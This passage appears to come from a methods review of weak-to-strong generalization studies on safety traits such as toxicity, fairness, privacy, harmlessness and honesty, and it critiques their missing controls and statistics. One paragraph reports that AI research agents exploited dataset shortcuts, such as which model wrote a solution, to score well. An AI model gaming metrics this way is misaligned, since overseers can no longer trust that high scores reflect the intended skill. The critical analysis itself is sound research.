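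The paper gives neither error ranges nor the number of test prompts. Suppose the test set was a tenth of the data, about 1,150 prompts, and the supervisor and student gave different answers on 15% of them. The 95% interval for the student's original gain of 2.5 points would then run from about 0.3 to 4.7 points. The further 0.4 points from voting could easily be due to chance.

For toxicity, the models learned to continue sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from the web. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored each text from 0 to 1. Ye and colleagues trained on texts that scored below 0.5, then measured the average toxicity of what the models wrote. The weak model scored 0.259, the student 0.222 and the ceiling 0.200. The paper prints a PGR of 0.373, but its own formula gives

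(0.259 − 0.222) / (0.259 − 0.200) = 0.63

The printed figure is the share of the gap that remained. With this corrected, recovery on toxicity is more than three times as high as on unsafe prompts.

This probably does not reflect a better grasp of toxicity. One of the student's sample continuations includes "i am a black knight in the face of the world", and another is equally incoherent. A model can get a low toxicity score by producing nonsense, without having learned to avoid insults. The same classifier also selected the training text and scored the results, so any consistent mistakes would affect both. Human ratings of toxicity and fluency would address both problems.

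In the legal task, the models judged whether an extract from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. The student did better than its supervisor, and Ye and colleagues rightly reported balanced accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy. The safety task used the same pair of models, so the results could have made a useful comparison, but the paper shows the legal results only in a chart, without a PGR, and does not match the tasks on label quality or difficulty.

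### Fairness, robustness and privacy

Pawelczyk and colleagues studied traits a model shows in its behaviour rather than concepts it judges. They used Pythia models, mainly a 14-million-parameter supervisor and a 410-million-parameter student. Each trait had its own data, score and form of extra training.

| Trait | Data | Score | Extra training for the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Census records of 48,842 people | Difference between the shares of men and women whom the model predicts to earn over $50,000 | A penalty when predictions vary with sex |
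| Robustness to new styles | Film reviews rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English | Accuracy on the rewritten reviews | Random noise in the numbers that represent each word |
| Robustness to attacks | Six language tasks with inputs altered to mislead models | Accuracy on the altered inputs | Practice on altered inputs |
| Privacy | 10,000 emails from the company Enron | How much of an email the model reproduces from its opening words | Limits on each example's influence, plus random noise |

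The team used three training setups: no extra training, extra training for the supervisor only, and extra training for both the supervisor and the student. They counted a trait as carrying over if the student did better than its supervisor but worse than the ceiling.

| Extra training | Fairness | New styles | Attacks | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor only | No | Yes | No | No |
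| Both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

These are three of the four conditions in a 2×2 design. In the missing condition, only the student gets the extra training. Without it, readers cannot tell how much of the improvement in the last row came from the supervisor's labels and how much from the student's own training.

In the privacy test, for example, the student reproduced 45% of the email text when neither model had extra training. Giving the supervisor extra training reduced this to 44%, and also giving it to the student reduced it to 26%. When the training is added in this order, the student's training accounts for 18 of the 19 percentage points.

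Privacy could not have transferred in the usual sense, because the ceiling model was no more private than the supervisor, so there was no gap to recover. Pawelczyk and colleagues explain that larger models memorise more, and that the score measures how much each model reveals of its own training data. The supervisor's extra training protected the emails it had seen, but the student learned from a different set. Neither low salience nor label noise is needed to explain the result. The result also provides little evidence about whether weak labels could teach a model to judge if a text reveals private information, which would be a more typical weak-to-strong task.

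In the robustness results, the supervisor scored 72% accuracy on restyled reviews after extra training, and the student scored 75%. A larger model that is better at judging ordinary reviews will usually be better at judging restyled ones too, so the student's 3-point lead may reflect general accuracy rather than robustness. Comparing how much accuracy each model loses between ordinary and restyled reviews would help separate the two. Label errors are also possible, because restyling a review can change how positive it sounds, and the set-up does not include a check of the labels afterwards.

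Results for attacks were less stable. Extra training raised the supervisor's accuracy on altered inputs from 71% to 78%, and a student without that training could not beat the supervisor. With a 70-million-parameter model as supervisor, the student could not beat it even when both had the extra training. The team suggests that the student may already have enough capacity to become robust by itself, or that the size difference affects transfer, but did not test either idea.

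Fairness improved by up to 3 percentage points, which cut unfairness by about 60%, while accuracy fell by no more than 1.5%. Errors in the income labels cannot distort this fairness score directly, since it depends only on the model's predictions and each person's recorded sex. But the student's fairness penalty also uses recorded sex, which gives the student information that the weak labels don't contain. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor's labels made the student fair.

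Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the study under the same title at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They report the same overall pattern. Fairness and both kinds of robustness improve significantly when both models get the extra training, but privacy does not carry over.

### Harmlessness and honesty since 2025

Le and colleagues come closest to comparing a safety trait with another trait under the same conditions, using the same model pairs and training procedure for harmlessness and helpfulness. They did not match the accuracy gaps, though, and some gaps were too small for a reliable PGR. They therefore also report the student's gain over its supervisor in percentage points, on the dataset it trained on and on others.

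They suspect that training on weak labels pulls the strong model's activations towards features specific to one dataset. Their method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty for moving away from the original model:

loss = disagreement with the weak labels + λ × average squared change in the activations

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one test on a new helpfulness dataset, ANCHOR raised the student's gain over its supervisor from 0.60 to 4.41 points. Across the main results, it was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons.

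This resembles a salience experiment because the weak labels stay the same while the training changes what happens to the model's representations. But the penalty might help either by keeping a broad concept of harmlessness prominent or by stopping the student from fitting the supervisor's errors. Measuring the salience of harm before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

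Osooli and colleagues examined the strong model's errors closely but trained no strong ceiling, so PGR cannot be calculated from their results. They divided each dataset into three parts: one to train the weak model on human labels, one for the weak model to relabel, and one for testing. They trained each model either by imitating preferred replies or by reinforcement learning, which gave four combinations of weak and strong training on each of two datasets.

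When both models were trained with reinforcement learning, 45.7% of the strong model's errors on PKU-SafeRLHF were confident errors on items where the weak model was unsure. On HH-RLHF, the same combination gave 7.3%, and the highest figure, 16.2%, came with a weak model trained by imitation. The weak model's training method therefore seems to affect where the strong model goes wrong, although the authors call this evidence exploratory.

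The rank correlation between these errors and the spread of the strong model's scores is 0.93 across only eight settings, or 0.89 without the most extreme one. The study took human preferences as the truth, but other studies have found many disputable labels in HH-RLHF, so some of the "confident errors" may be correct answers scored against wrong labels.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested supervisors on data unlike their training data. In one experiment, supervisors trained on helpfulness preferences labelled harmlessness preferences for a larger Qwen model. In another, the supervisors had trained on harmlessness preferences. The student's task was the same in both, so comparing them is a rare test of how the source of weak labels affects a safety task. The comparison doesn't separate two causes, however, because a supervisor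 trained on helpfulness has learned a different definition of the better reply and is also less familiar with the kinds of prompts in the harmlessness data.

RAVEN has the student learn how much weight to give each of several supervisors. It starts with the examples on which all the supervisors agree, so it would keep any error they share. The paper reports a 33% improvement over the best alternative on preference alignment, measured by how often GPT-4o preferred the model's replies. The score therefore depends partly on how GPT-4o judges harmlessness.

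The automated research by Wen and colleagues tested chat preferences, mathematics and coding, but not honesty or harmlessness separately. It is still useful here because its AI agents found competing features that people had missed. In the coding data, the agents grouped solutions by which language model had written them, then used the groups to guess which were correct. The researchers had already balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every difficulty level to prevent an easier shortcut. On mathematics and coding, methods that exploited such shortcuts also did well on the harder test data, so a high PGR on a new test set does not prove that a method elicited the intended concept.

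One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.75 on chat preferences, would be especially risky on a task with low salience. It trained only on the half of the examples that scored best on several signals. Two of these signals give higher scores to weak labels that can be predicted from the strong model's internal representation, so the method could discard correct labels for the same reason as Zhu and colleagues' audit algorithm, which compares each text with its neighbours.

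There is less evidence on honesty. *Weak-to-Strong Honesty Alignment via Learning-to-Rank Supervision* (2025) uses a small amount of data to train a weak model to be honest, then trains a larger model on labels from that process. It reports large gains in honesty despite flawed labels. Those gains would be expected if honesty were salient in the larger model, but also if most label errors were random.

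*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) provides written guidance for its human annotators, which is one element of good adjudication. The guidance covers physical and psychological harm, illegal activities, hate speech, misinformation and effects on vulnerable people. It treats helpfulness separately, which should reduce confusion between harmless and useless replies. However, a list of harms does not settle every difficult case, such as a reply that states a dangerous dose as a warning.

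### What the gains from filtering show

Two recent methods suggest that when removing doubtful weak labels improves a student, at least part of the gain comes from something other than reduced label noise. Neither paper tests a safety task.

Lang and colleagues trained the strong model to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. When that probability is above 80%, their method replaces the weak label with the strong model's own answer. Otherwise, it mixes the weak label, weighted at 90%, with the labels of similar questions, weighted at 10%. The table gives the performance gap recovered (PGR) with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter strong model.

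| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 45% | 18% | 21% |
| Weak labels, plus training to predict what the model knows | 64% | 33% | 30% |
| Weak labels smoothed with those of similar questions | 63% | 31% | 21% |
| Full method | 71% | 41% | 45% |

The second row is the most informative for diagnosis. There, the student trained on the unaltered weak labels while also learning to predict whether it could answer questions from another dataset, ARC. This produced about three quarters of the full method's gain on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA. Cleaner weak labels cannot explain these gains. The extra task used reference answers from ARC, so it may have made correctness more salient to the student or taught it something new.

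These differences are uncertain. On SciQ, the supervisor and ceiling were only 9.6 points apart, so a one-point change in accuracy shifts PGR by about 10 points. The paper gives no error ranges.

Reinforcing the student's own answers can also lower PGR. On BoolQ, the confidence objective of Burns and colleagues gave a PGR of 33% with the Qwen supervisor but −11% with GPT-2, compared with 4% for plain training. The full method gave 15% with GPT-2.

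The classifier that predicts the model's knowledge doesn't always transfer to other datasets. Trained only on ARC, it had an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ, 0.64 on the commonsense test Winogrande and 0.48 on school mathematics, which is no better than guessing. On a harm task, a student might confidently label any reply about a lethal dose harmful, and the method would then replace a correct "harmless" weak label with the student's mistake.

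Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested their filter more thoroughly. It uses the weak model's internal activations to assess each weak label. In the chess tests, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised larger ones. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles each student solved after training on different selections of puzzles and labels.

| Training puzzles | Labels | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
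|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Weak | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| As easy as the filtered puzzles | Weak | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Filtered | Weak | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered | Reference | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Same number, unfiltered | Reference | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

The filter favours easier puzzles, so the second row shows how much of the gain comes from easier puzzles alone. They account for most of it for the smallest student and none of it for the two largest.

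Comparing the first and last rows gives a rough estimate of how much label errors matter without the filter. For the 4B student, reference labels add 9.3 points and the filter adds 8.4, so the filter may work mainly by removing wrong labels. For the 14B student, reference labels add only 1.8 points while the filter adds 6.0, so most of the filter's gain probably comes from something else, such as which puzzles it selects. So the same method on the same task can help one student mainly by reducing label noise and another mainly by changing the examples.

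The study in the fourth row also included a small relabelling experiment. About 95% of the filtered weak labels matched the reference labels, and the team replaced the rest. Every student did worse afterwards, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Stockfish, a chess engine, rated many of the moves marked wrong as stronger than the reference moves, so some of the apparent errors were faults in the reference labels. Safety datasets lack this kind of independent check, since no program can settle whether a reply is harmful.

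The filter also worked on a difficult mathematics dataset, where only 69% of the selected labels were correct. Students trained on those labels still got about 91% to 92% of the improvement that reference labels gave over no training, so label accuracy is evidently a poor guide to a filter's value there too.

The paper calls many of its results "near-lossless", meaning that a statistical test found no significant difference from training on reference labels. This is a weaker standard than showing that any difference is small. The filter also left a large gap in some settings. For example, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo student solved 41.2% of the chess puzzles with filtered labels and 52.9% with reference labels.

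Training the filter for harm would require labels for harm or a similar task. In the study, the filter transferred well between datasets with the same format but worse when the format changed. If its training labels came from annotators who react to dangerous subjects rather than to actual harm, the filter could learn to trust the weak labels that repeat their mistake.

### The reasons authors give

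Few of the papers explain why they left a control out. Ye and colleagues call their work a pilot and plan to extend it to other tasks. Osooli and colleagues present the lack of a ceiling as a practical advantage, because their measure needs only confidence scores and held-out preferences. They also say a fuller analysis would need other model families, more datasets and controlled changes to the weak model's training.

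Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran their detailed checks on chess because models may already have seen the answers to other benchmarks, and because an engine can judge alternative moves. They leave noisy human labels to future work. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their weak and strong models differ only in size. Wen and colleagues chose a problem that a computer could score, because the agents needed frequent feedback.

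None of these reasons explains the lack of adjudicated safety labels. One likely reason is the time required, because judging 8,000 training labels twice would take about 270 hours in the worked example. The two controls also come from largely separate lines of research. Nahum and colleagues relabelled data and retrained models on it, but without a weak supervisor. Canavan and colleagues changed salience most cleanly in mathematics, where the answers were already known and adjudication would have added little.
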